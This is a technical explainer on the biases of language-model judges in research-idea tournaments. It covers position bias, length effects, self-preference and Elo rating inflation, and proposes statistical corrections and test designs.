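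*BayesJudge* (2026) reports counts of this kind for three judges of news summaries. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the second position won both times on 273 pairs and the first position on 27, which gives the second position an advantage of about 200 points. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38, an advantage of about 50 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they were 794 and 1, which is too one-sided to measure the advantage precisely. A newer model can therefore have a much stronger position bias than an older one.

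### Random order shrinks the gaps

Randomising which idea comes first stops position bias from favouring any idea in the long run. But the verdicts are still less informative, because some of them depend on the order rather than the ideas. In their paper on *OSCAR*, a rating method for judges with an order bias, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the fitted gaps between competitors of similar quality shrink by a factor of about 1 − *D*², where *D* is the difference between the two positions' win rates when the competitors are equally good. If the second position wins 75% of these matches, *D* is 0.5 and the gaps shrink to about three quarters of their real size.

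The table extends the earlier calculation of how many verdicts it takes to detect a real 100-point gap 80% of the time.

| Even matches won by the second place | Apparent gap | Verdicts needed, ignoring order | Verdicts needed, with balanced order and an order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 points | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 96 points | 110 | 105 |
| 75% | 76 points | 170 | 130 |
| 90% | 37 points | 700 | 250 |

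When presentation order is randomized, a judge's mild preference for one position does almost no harm, but a strong preference wastes most of the comparisons. Adding a term for presentation order to the rating model restores the size of the estimated gaps between ideas but recovers only part of the lost information.

Liu and colleagues also checked the shrinkage on real judges. They estimated each judge's lean on one set of questions, then fitted its ratings on another set with and without the order term. Across 15 judges, the shrinkage closely matched the prediction. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the fit ranked claude-v1 first without the order term and GPT-4 first with it. Human voters had also ranked GPT-4 first.

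Coin tosses also leave some ideas in one position too often. If 200 ideas have five matches each, about six will come first every time and another six will always come second. The scheduler can avoid this without adding matches by balancing how often each idea comes first and second.

### A fixed order can manufacture progress

Suppose a judge picks the idea shown second in 60% of matches between equally good ideas. An idea that is always shown second will then settle about 70 Elo points above equally good opponents, since 400 × log10(0.6/0.4) is about 70. A scheduler can cause this by accident if it adds new ideas to the end of a list and always shows the earlier entry first, because every new idea is then shown second when it meets an older one.

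Now suppose that the agent writes ten generations of ideas, all equally good, and that each generation plays only the one before it. Each generation beats its predecessor 60% of the time, so ratings rise by about 70 points per generation. The tenth ends about 630 points above the first, which implies that it would win 97% of matches between them. If every generation instead plays every other equally often, and the later one still wins 60% of the time, the false rise is only about 125 points.

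This calculation assumes a hypothetical scheduler and is not a finding about Co-Scientist or any other named system. It shows why a rising rating means little unless the order of presentation is known.

Adding a term for presentation order to the rating model cannot always correct the ratings afterwards. If each generation of ideas has played only the previous one and has always been presented second, a 70-point advantage for being second predicts exactly the same verdicts as a 70-point improvement in every generation. To distinguish the two, the operator has to replay some of the matches in the opposite order. A hundred replays would usually be enough to detect an order effect of this size. If order alone explained the results, the new ideas would win about 60% of the original matches and 40% of the replays.

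### How large the effect is on research ideas

Four studies have swapped the order of research ideas or hypotheses.

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the main hypotheses of papers from 12 disciplines with 15 model-written alternatives each. A judge was correct if it preferred the published hypothesis. Eleven models judged pairs in both orders, and the share of pairs on which a model contradicted itself ranged from 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 92% for Llama-3.1-8B. These models are old, but newer ones also change their verdicts when the order is swapped.

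*Ideation Arena* had each of 11 judges make 500 comparisons of research proposals in both orders. Ten judges chose the same proposal in both orders between 70.6% (Mistral Large) and 92.5% (Qwen3-Max) of the time. GPT-4o did so 45.0% of the time, no better than choosing at random.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) compared 1,200 pairs of proposals from four models, presenting each pair in both orders. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the same winner both times for 950 pairs (79%). A second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, did so for 980 (82%).

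Order mattered most when the writers were evenly matched. Gemini failed to give a consistent winner on 72 of the 200 pairs between the two strongest writers, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 16 pairs between GPT-5.2 and the weakest writer, DeepSeek-V3.2. The average consistency across a whole pool will therefore overstate how consistent the verdicts are among the finalists.

The direction of the bias also varies. Most of the models in *ResearchBench* that had a strong bias favoured the first hypothesis. *ResearchBench* attributes this to language models processing text in sequence, which favours the first input. That can't be a general rule, because the three judges in *BayesJudge* and the judge in Google's test of Co-Scientist leaned toward the second position.

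In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested for order effects by swapping the order of the hypotheses in 2,000 matches with each of two Gemini models. They compared a simple prompt, which asks for a short rationale and a winner, with a debate prompt, which has the model simulate a panel of experts who summarise, question and criticise both hypotheses over three to five turns before choosing. With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a "second player advantage", favouring the hypothesis presented second, which the debate prompt almost removed.

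This is encouraging evidence for debate prompts, but Gottweis and colleagues present it as histograms of score differences without giving the size of the advantage. An operator therefore can't convert the advantage into rating points or estimate how much it might have affected a tournament. The published pseudocode also doesn't specify how the system decides which hypothesis comes first.

The researchers also measured accuracy on matches in which one idea was correct. On 2,000 matches chosen regardless of rating, the two prompts were about equally accurate with Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the simple prompt had the stronger position bias. The debate prompt was more accurate with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas it was more accurate with both models. So removing position bias doesn't always make a judge more accurate, and the debate prompt's advantage was clearest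 for highly rated ideas, where Co-Scientist uses debates.

A judge that gives the same verdict in both presentation orders can still be wrong. In *ResearchBench*, Llama-3.1-70B changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 39% of pairs, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. But Llama chose the wrong hypothesis in both orders on 53% of pairs and the right one on only 8%, while GPT-4o was wrong both times on 12% and right both times on 27%. Likewise, the most consistent judge in *Ideation Arena* was not the one that agreed most often with experts.

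### Length and polish

Raw figures on length are easy to misread. *Ideation Arena* counted how often the longer proposal won in matches between systems whose ratings were within 100 points of each other.

| Criterion | Experts chose the longer | Model judges chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
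| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

Both the judges and the experts favoured longer proposals on most criteria. Some of that preference is probably justified, since a proposal needs more words to name its data, controls and measurements. The experts' preference was strongest on specificity, which depends on such detail. A longer description doesn't make an idea newer, so it is more worrying that, on novelty and significance, the judges chose the longer proposal about six percentage points more often than the experts did.

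A rating model can include length in the same way as order. *Ideation Arena* takes the difference between the logarithms of the two proposals' lengths, multiplies it by a coefficient, and adds the result to the difference between their scores. With a coefficient of 0.5, a proposal twice as long as its opponent would have a 60-point advantage. Applying this adjustment to the expert votes produced rankings of the 24 systems that had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with the original ones, so a fair number of systems changed places. The adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may have penalised some systems for being thorough.

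*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating the effects of order, length and a judge's preference for particular models in one fit. This works for ranking models, because each model writes many texts of different lengths. In an ordinary idea tournament, each idea has only one text, so its content and length stay the same in every match and the fit can't separate their effects. It can still estimate the effect of order, because the same idea can come first in one match and second in the next.

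To measure the effect of length, the operator therefore has to change the length of an idea without changing its content. For example, a model can write a short and a long version of each of 20 ideas, and a person can check that neither version adds or loses anything important. Each version then plays the same five opponents in both orders. The resulting 400 verdicts, 200 for each length, would reveal a difference in win rate of roughly ten percentage points. The same design can measure the effect of polish by using a plain version and a fluent one.

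Wang and colleagues ran a related check on 20 proposals. They reworded the proposals without changing their substance, and the judge called every comparison between an edited version and its original a tie. When they introduced a subtle flaw instead, the judge usually preferred the original. The judge was allowed to call ties and was instructed to reward small, testable designs over grand ones, which may have helped. But two versions of one proposal are easy to recognise as equivalent, so style could still affect a verdict on two different proposals. Comparing both versions with other ideas is a harder test.

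Making the texts alike before the tournament is usually simpler. Si and colleagues gave their human and AI writers the same template, with sections for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test afterwards, experts trying to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

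A word limit for each section would control length too. Rewriting 200 ideas takes 200 model calls, fewer than the 500 comparisons in the Stanford agent's tournament. But the rewriting may remove the detail that made an idea workable, and a person has to check for that. Although the experts failed to spot the AI ideas, a model judge might still recognize them from patterns in the wording that people don't notice.

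### Choosing a remedy for position bias

| Remedy | Extra cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders and call a split a tie | Twice as many verdicts | Gaps still look too small |
| Randomise or balance the order | None | Gaps still look too small, with more noise |
| Fit an order term | None, if the data include both orders | Bias that varies from pair to pair |
| Use a debate prompt | Several times as much text per verdict | Any bias that the debate doesn't remove |

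Judging both orders is the easiest remedy to explain. It cancels the advantage of position within each pair and gives a useful list of pairs the judge can't separate. But counting a tie as half a win for each side is the same as averaging the two verdicts, so the gaps shrink just as they do with random order. In *OSCAR*, averaging the two orders for one judge, Llama-4-Scout, gave a response to quality only 54% as large as the one estimated with an order term.

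An operator can avoid the shrinkage by dropping the split pairs, fitting the ratings to the rest and halving every rating gap. Halving is necessary because an idea now has to win twice to count as the winner, which squares its odds. If A beats B 64% of the time without position bias, it wins both of two verdicts 41% of the time and loses both 13% of the time. A therefore wins 76% of the consistent pairs, which implies a gap of 200 points when the real gap is 100. However, the closest pairs split most often, so this method discards the most data on the finalists.

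Wang and colleagues left out their 250 unstable pairs and reported them separately. Counting them as ties gave the same order for the four models. When they assigned every unstable pair in the least favourable way, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, but the order within each half could change. An operator can run the same check on a shortlist without collecting new verdicts. If an idea stays on the shortlist under only one treatment of the unstable pairs, the verdicts don't establish that it belongs there.

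Balancing the presentation order and fitting an order term is the best choice for a large first stage. It needs no extra verdicts, so the whole budget can go to matching ideas against new opponents. Its weakness is that it assumes order has the same effect on every pair. *DIAL* cites evidence that order effects vary with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so an estimate from the whole pool may not suit the finalists. Judging every pair of finalists in both orders is worth the extra verdicts.

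A debate prompt is meant to prevent the bias, but it needs its own swap test because Google tested its version on only two models. It can also have side effects, such as the extra contradictions that Xu, Ruis and colleagues found when their judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Co-Scientist uses debates only for its top-ranked hypotheses, so bias in the simpler comparisons between lower-ranked ones can still affect which hypotheses reach the debates.

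Some judges are too biased to be worth correcting. In *OSCAR*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. At that level, even a perfect correction would need at least 25 times as many verdicts as an unbiased judge would, so it is better to use another model. Because the size and direction of the bias differ between models, an operator should repeat the swap test after changing the judge or prompt.

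## Measuring whether the judge favours its own model's ideas

A judge that gives the same verdict whichever idea it sees first can still favour an idea because its own model wrote it. Whether this self-preference changes the ranking depends on which ideas are in the pool. If the judge's model wrote all of them, a uniform preference for that model's text does not change the ranking, but a preference for its most typical text does.

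### Two terms for self-preference

Self-preference adds two terms to an idea's Bradley-Terry score:

*s* = *q* + *b* × *own* + *c* × *typical*

Here *q* is the score the idea would get from this judge without self-preference. *Own* is 1 if the judge's model wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so *b* is a fixed bonus. *Typical* is how closely the text resembles what the judge's model tends to write. One way to measure it is the average log-probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), in standard deviations above or below the pool's average. Each extra standard deviation adds *c* to the score.

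When A meets B, the log-odds that A wins are

(*q*A − *q*B) + *b*(*own*A − *own*B) + *c*(*typical*A − *typical*B)

If the judge's model wrote both ideas, *own*A − *own*B is zero and the bonus cancels. This happens in every match of the Stanford agent's tournament, so the ranking would be the same whatever the value of *b*.

The typicality term doesn't cancel, because texts from the same model differ in how typical they are. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.2 units, Y is two standard deviations more typical, and *c* is 0.15. Y's 0.3 advantage from typicality outweighs X's 0.2 advantage in quality, so Y wins 52% of their matches and, with enough matches, ranks above X.

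This is a problem for an operator looking for exceptional ideas, since those may be the least typical. The harm is probably smaller than it sounds, because log-probability reflects how predictable the wording is as well as the content, and a model can describe an unusual idea in its usual phrases.

The coherence and order-swap tests can't detect either term. Each idea gets the same bonus against every opponent and in both positions, so the verdicts still fit a single ranking.

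### When outside ideas compete

The bonus matters once the pool includes ideas from other sources. If *b* is 0.4, an idea from the judge's own model wins 60% of matches against equally good outside ideas, an advantage of about 70 Elo points.

A head start of that size has a large effect on a shortlist. Suppose half the pool comes from the judge's model and half from outside, the two halves are equally good, and scores within each half have a standard deviation of one unit (174 points). If the top quarter of the pool is shortlisted, it will include 31% of the model's own ideas and 19% of the outside ideas.

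Gottweis and colleagues ran a mixed tournament, with Co-Scientist's ideas competing against experts' guesses and the outputs of other models. With a bonus of 0.4, Co-Scientist's ideas would finish about 70 points above equally good guesses from experts. A 70-point lead would then be no evidence that the system's ideas were better, and a 150-point lead would reflect a real difference of only about 80. The typicality term would probably widen the gap, because human-written text is likely to be less predictable to Gemini. Ideas from any other Gemini model might receive part of the bonus, so comparisons with them would be less distorted.

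The value of 0.4 is only an illustration. Finding the real value is hard, and researchers have disagreed about how to do it.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave the first influential evidence of *self-preference*, in which a model favours its own output. The paper distinguishes this from *self-recognition*, in which a model can tell its own output from other text. Neither term implies that the model has any notion of itself.

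Panickssery and colleagues had language models judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. They concluded that recognition contributes to the preference. For some models and data sets, reversing the labels that named each summary's source reversed the preference. An operator should therefore remove model names from proposals before a tournament.

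A judge could also favour its own model's text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, meaning text that the judge's model can easily predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so it benefits, but so would text in the same style from another source.

Recognition would give every text from the judge's model a bonus, as *b* does. Familiarity works through *c* and can affect a tournament in which all the ideas come from one model.

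### When a judge is right to prefer its own text

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer, but a strong model may pick its own answer because that answer is better. Most later studies are attempts to control for quality, and their results differ mainly because they use different controls.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. Because the answers could be checked, the researchers could separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge preferred its own right answer to a wrong one, from harmful self-preference, where it preferred its own wrong answer to a right one.

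Much of the preference was legitimate. On maths problems where only one answer was right, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts in its own favour were correct. But in the few cases where its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Models that were better at a task tended to make fewer mistakes, but to choose their own answer more often when it was wrong.

This kind of error need not depend on who wrote the idea. A model that treats a false statement as true will write it and will also vote for it when someone else writes it. In a research tournament, a judge that treats an incorrect disease mechanism as correct would favour every drug based on it, whoever proposed the drug.

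Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models as the standard. Their score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's win rate for the same answers. In the notation above, with *d* for the quality gap, it estimates the average of

σ(*d* + *b*) − σ(*d*)

where σ is the logistic curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time. That looks like mild self-preference by Qwen. But the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. In a check on 100 other comparisons, the panel agreed with people on 74.

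The score depends on both the bonus and how evenly the two sides are matched. A bonus of 0.4 raises the favoured side's chance of winning by ten percentage points in an even match, but by only three if an unbiased judge would pick that side 90% of the time.

A worse problem is that a weak judge can appear to favour its own answers when it is only guessing. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives those answers 8%, the judge's measured self-preference is 42 points, even though it has none. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 against a model 140 times its size, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, but small models may score higher only because they can't tell good answers from bad ones.

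### Comparing the judge's mistakes with its other mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether a judge that prefers its own worse answer does so because it wrote that answer. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a competing answer and recorded the probability that the judge gave to its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the same competitor, and asked again. If the judge was just as likely to choose the other model's answer, authorship did not explain its mistake.

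They applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. (The paper's abstract uses the 89.6% for a different quantity, but this reading matches the main text and the conclusion.) Half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

For the Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, the control reversed the apparent effect of size:

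| Judge's size, billions of parameters | Chance given to its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The small models chose bad answers about half the time, whether the answers were their own or another model's. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes depended on which model had written the answer. Current research agents use strong models, so the bottom rows are more relevant.

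Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Among summaries that GPT-5 rated as worse than their competitors, both judges were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own than another model's. These results come from 59 to 173 summaries per test and rely on GPT-5's quality ratings, but they weaken the original demonstration considerably.

The 89.6% shows only that most of the errors weren't favouritism. Those verdicts were still wrong and can still do harm, and hiding authorship would not fix them. The control also underestimates favouritism if the replacement answer comes from another model in the judge's family, because it then removes any preference for the whole family along with the errors.

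Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues later applied the control and found that step-by-step reasoning helped some judges but made several Qwen models worse.

### Matching answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked at choices between similarly rated answers instead of at mistakes. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of ten, and the researchers paired answers whose average marks were within a quarter of a point of each other. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs of other models' answers.

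Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Models from one developer also differed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 23 points above its baseline and DeepSeek-R1-0528 10 points below. An operator therefore can't assume that *b* is positive or reuse an earlier model's estimate.

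The differences are large when converted to rating points. If LongCat is as consistent when judging its own answers as when judging other models', it chose the other answer in both orders about 13% of the time. A split of 74 to 13 implies a head start of about 150 points for its own answers, after halving the gap because only consistent pairs count. The same calculation gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers a handicap of about 105 points.

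These figures are less certain because matching answers on noisy marks doesn't fully match them on quality. The two scoring models' marks had a rank correlation of only 0.66, so when a strong and a weak model get the same mark, the strong model's answer is probably still a little better.

The baseline also fails to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues meant it to. Each outside pair can enter the baseline with either answer as the target, so on average the baseline equals half the share of outside pairs that the judge decides consistently. It therefore corrects only for indecision. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, the method counts that liking as self-preference, so the result combines *b* with *c* and with any other taste that the judge's own text satisfies.

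Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% by asking the judge to choose a winner on each of five criteria and taking the majority. In an idea tournament, however, majorities across criteria can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Two larger figures and a null result

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 30 September 2026) reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Arena runs the voting site where people compare models' answers. The size of this preference in rating points depends on how often people choose the model's responses. If people choose them 40% of the time and the model chooses them 68% of the time, the difference equals about 200 rating points. If people choose them 30% of the time and the model 51%, it equals about 155.

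A ratio of this kind can also make a judge that chooses at random look biased. If people choose a model's responses 30% of the time, a judge that tosses a coin will choose them 50% of the time, which is 67% more often. People's votes reflect taste as much as quality, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between models and people.

Screening job applications is closer to shortlisting ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a résumé experiment, which reports a bias against human-written résumés of 68% to 88% for major models, after controlling for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. In the example above, a bonus of 0.4 made the model's own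 ideas about 67% more likely to make the cut.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no such effect in a different task. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, such as a rule to use only capital letters. A program confirmed that the draft broke the instruction and that a small edit would fix it. Then either the model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, or a model from another family decided whether to accept the edit.

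Across 85 drafts by four models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so if anything the model that wrote the draft was more likely to accept corrections. The study's strengths are that a program decided what was correct and that the model treated as the author had actually written the draft, instead of just being told that it had.

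However, the comparison models varied widely in strictness, rejecting between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on whose drafts they were reviewing. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and a bonus of 0.4 would shift an even match by only ten points. Accepting a small edit that satisfies a clear rule is also very different from choosing between two research proposals. Still, the result shows that a model's authorship doesn't distort every decision it makes about its own text, and it gives a reason to expect less bias where a claim can be checked.

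### Preference for sibling models

An agent can easily use one model to write ideas and another from the same family to judge them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shared family affects the verdicts, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from every family compared answers from each pair of families to 194 requests, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw an answer it had written.

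Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its support, and the other judges gave them an average of 54.4%. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own families by 7.6 percentage points, although Yi's answers still lost slightly more than half their matches before the Yi judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and slightly below zero for Yi, but that difference mostly reflects quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

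The advantage was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average was 6.7. A check against human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons barely changed the estimate. On average, an answer from the judge's family won 55.1% of its matches, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.2, or 36 rating points. The true preference may be stronger, because more than half of all pairs had different winners in the two orders and counted as ties.

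This study also comes closest to estimating both terms. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text, so the judge gave each token of its family's text about twice the probability. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116. The bonus in a single match is roughly three quarters of that coefficient, because the regression compares the family's answers with all others, including those that lost to them. In rating points, the bonus fell from about 39 to about 15.

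Predictability had a separate effect. A text that was one standard deviation more predictable than its opponent gained 0.144, or about 25 points. Most texts in a pool from a single model will differ by less than that, so this effect should usually be smaller there. Some of it may also be deserved, since clear writing is often easy to predict. The 61% drop in the family coefficient therefore doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias.

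Other results on related models are mixed. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. A judge may therefore also favour a competitor from another developer if it was trained on such data. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories and found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family.

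None of the studies described here used research ideas. Their judges compared news summaries, everyday answers, maths solutions, code, résumés and stories, or decided whether to accept edits. Research proposals are more like the open-ended tasks than the checkable ones, and in open-ended tasks some self-preference usually remained after the controls. But the estimates range from a disadvantage of about 105 points for the judge's own model to an advantage of about 150, which is too wide to provide a correction for any particular tournament.

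### A test with rewritten ideas

As with length, an operator can't estimate *b* and *c* from an ordinary tournament's verdicts, because each idea has only one text. Rewriting solves this by giving the same idea two texts.

1. Choose 20 ideas from the judge's model and 20 from outside, either from people or from another model family. Have experts who don't know the sources choose the outside ideas to match the others in quality.
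2. Have the judge's model rewrite all 40 ideas, and have a model from another family do the same. Ask a person to check that no version gains or loses anything important.
3. Match every version against the same ten reference ideas, written by a third family. Balance the order in which the judge sees them. This takes 800 verdicts.
4. Repeat the matches with a judge from a family that wrote none of the texts.

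Both versions of an idea are rewrites, so neither has the advantage of being the original. As in the test for length, the judge never compares the two versions with each other.

Suppose the first judge gives these win rates:

| | Words by the judge's model | Words by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from the judge's model | 58% | 49% |
| Outside ideas | 54% | 45% |

Text written by the judge's own model wins nine percentage points more often, regardless of who had the idea, which is an advantage of about 63 rating points. If the second judge also prefers that text by nine percentage points, the text is probably just better written. If the second judge shows no preference, self-preference by the first judge is the more likely explanation.

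The table also shows that ideas from the judge's own model won four percentage points more often than outside ideas written in the same words. This could mean that the judge favours content it would have generated itself, or that the experts matched the ideas imperfectly. With 400 verdicts on each side, the difference could also be due to chance. A sample of this size would detect a ten-point difference about 80% of the time.

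A logistic regression can then divide the 63 points between authorship and typicality. It needs one column for each idea (shared by both versions), one for each reference idea, one for whether the judge's model wrote the words, and one for typicality. The constant estimates the order effect. If a provider doesn't release log-probabilities, an open model from the same developer is a rough substitute. The operator should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole ideas, because the 20 verdicts on one idea aren't independent.

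The regression can separate the terms only if rewriting changes typicality more for some ideas than for others. If the change is about the same for all ideas, only the total effect is measurable, which is enough for a mixed pool. For a pool from one model, where only *c* matters, the judge's model can rewrite each idea twice, once in its usual style and once in a deliberately unusual one. Because the same model wrote both versions, any difference in win rate comes from typicality or writing quality, and the second judge helps tell those apart.

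If the bonus is large, having one model rewrite every entry cancels it. In principle this works even if the rewriter is the judge's own model, since every text then gets the same bonus. An outside rewriter also makes the text less like the judge's own writing. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tried paraphrases and synonyms on answers to reading questions. Roytburg and colleagues also applied their control to that experiment and found self-preference in only one of the three judges, so there may have been little for the paraphrases to remove.

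Rewriting can't remove a preference for familiar content, and subtracting *c* × *typical* from the ratings would penalise ideas that are predictable because they are clear. If the typicality term is large, it is safer to leave the ratings unchanged and have a person read the least typical ideas just below the cut.

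## What a rising rating shows when the verdicts also guide new ideas

When an agent writes new ideas based on the winners of earlier matches, the top ratings usually climb during the run. They should climb if the ideas are improving, but they also climb for reasons unrelated to quality. The judge's verdicts on later ideas are weak evidence of their quality when its earlier verdicts helped shape them.

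### Ten buckets of Co-Scientist ideas

Gottweis and colleagues tracked Co-Scientist's ratings on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, with some in fields such as mathematics and physics. They divided each run into ten equal periods. For the hypotheses from each period, they took the highest Elo rating and the average of the ten highest, then averaged both figures over all the goals. Both rose over the course of the run. The ratings also rose on a subset of 15 harder goals written by seven biomedical experts, and showed no sign of levelling off.

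The researchers interpret this as a gain in quality from more computing. A related graph tracks the ratings of the experts' own best guesses as Co-Scientist revised them, and the researchers state in its caption that the rating is "not based on independent ground truth". The revised guesses ended with higher ratings than the system's own ideas, but each revision also replaced an expert's wording with Gemini's, so self-preference could account for some of the rise in their ratings.

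Gottweis and colleagues also had four models, two of them from OpenAI, rank the outputs of several systems on the 15 goals. All four preferred Co-Scientist's. This is useful evidence about the final outputs, but it doesn't test the trend, because the models didn't compare Co-Scientist's early ideas with its late ones.

### Why top ratings climb when ideas stay the same

In an Elo match, the loser loses as many points as the winner gains. If every idea enters at 1200, the average rating stays at 1200 however good the ideas are. Suppose 50 equally good ideas have ratings near 1200, and the agent adds 50 weaker ones that should be rated 100 points lower. The old ideas will drift up to about 1250 and the new ones down to about 1150, so adding weaker ideas raises the best rating by about 50 points.

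Ratings also need time to spread out. With a step size of *K* = 32, each match against an average opponent closes only 4% to 5% of the gap between an idea's current rating and its eventual one, so an idea needs around 15 matches to get halfway. An idea 200 points better than average would be rated near 1300 after those 15 matches and would still be rising after 40. The best rating would therefore keep rising for a long time even if the agent added no new ideas to the pool.

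### A calculation for equally good ideas

Ratings spread out by chance even if all the ideas are equally good. The figures below are calculated, not measured from Co-Scientist. Google's published pseudocode gives the starting rating but not *K*, so the calculation uses the common value of 32.

Take two equally good ideas whose ratings are *d* points apart. Each wins half of their matches, but the Elo curve predicts a little more than half for the higher-rated one. Near its middle the curve has a slope of ln 10/1600, or 0.00144 per point, so the average match moves each rating towards the other by

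32 × 0.00144*d* = 0.046*d*

Chance also moves each rating up or down by 16 points, which is half of *K*.

The spread settles when these two effects balance. Square each rating's distance from the pool average and add the two squares. The pull lowers this sum by 2 × 0.046*d*² = 0.092*d*² per match, and the chance steps raise it by 2 × 16² = 512. (A much smaller term, from the square of the pull, makes little difference.) The two are equal when

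average *d*² = 512/0.092 ≈ 5,560

The variance of the gap between two unrelated ratings is twice the variance of one rating, so a single rating has a variance of about 2,780 and a standard deviation of about 53 points.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of 100 equally good ideas will be rated about 130 points above the average. A reader would infer that this idea beats an average one 68% of the time. The ten top-rated ideas would average about 90 points above the pool.

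| Equally good ideas in the pool | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81 points |
| 30 | 108 points |
| 100 | 132 points |
| 1,000 | 171 points |

The lead also grows with the number of matches. The standard deviation of the ratings is about 33 points after five matches per idea and 49 after 20. If a run starts with ten ideas that have played five matches each and ends with 100 whose ratings have settled, its best rating will rise from about 1250 to about 1330 even if the ideas are no better.

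A smaller *K* reduces the spread, which is proportional to the square root of *K*. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that the variance is at most proportional to the step size, and *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the ratings converge to the true strengths as *K* approaches zero. However, a smaller *K* also means that real differences take longer to appear.

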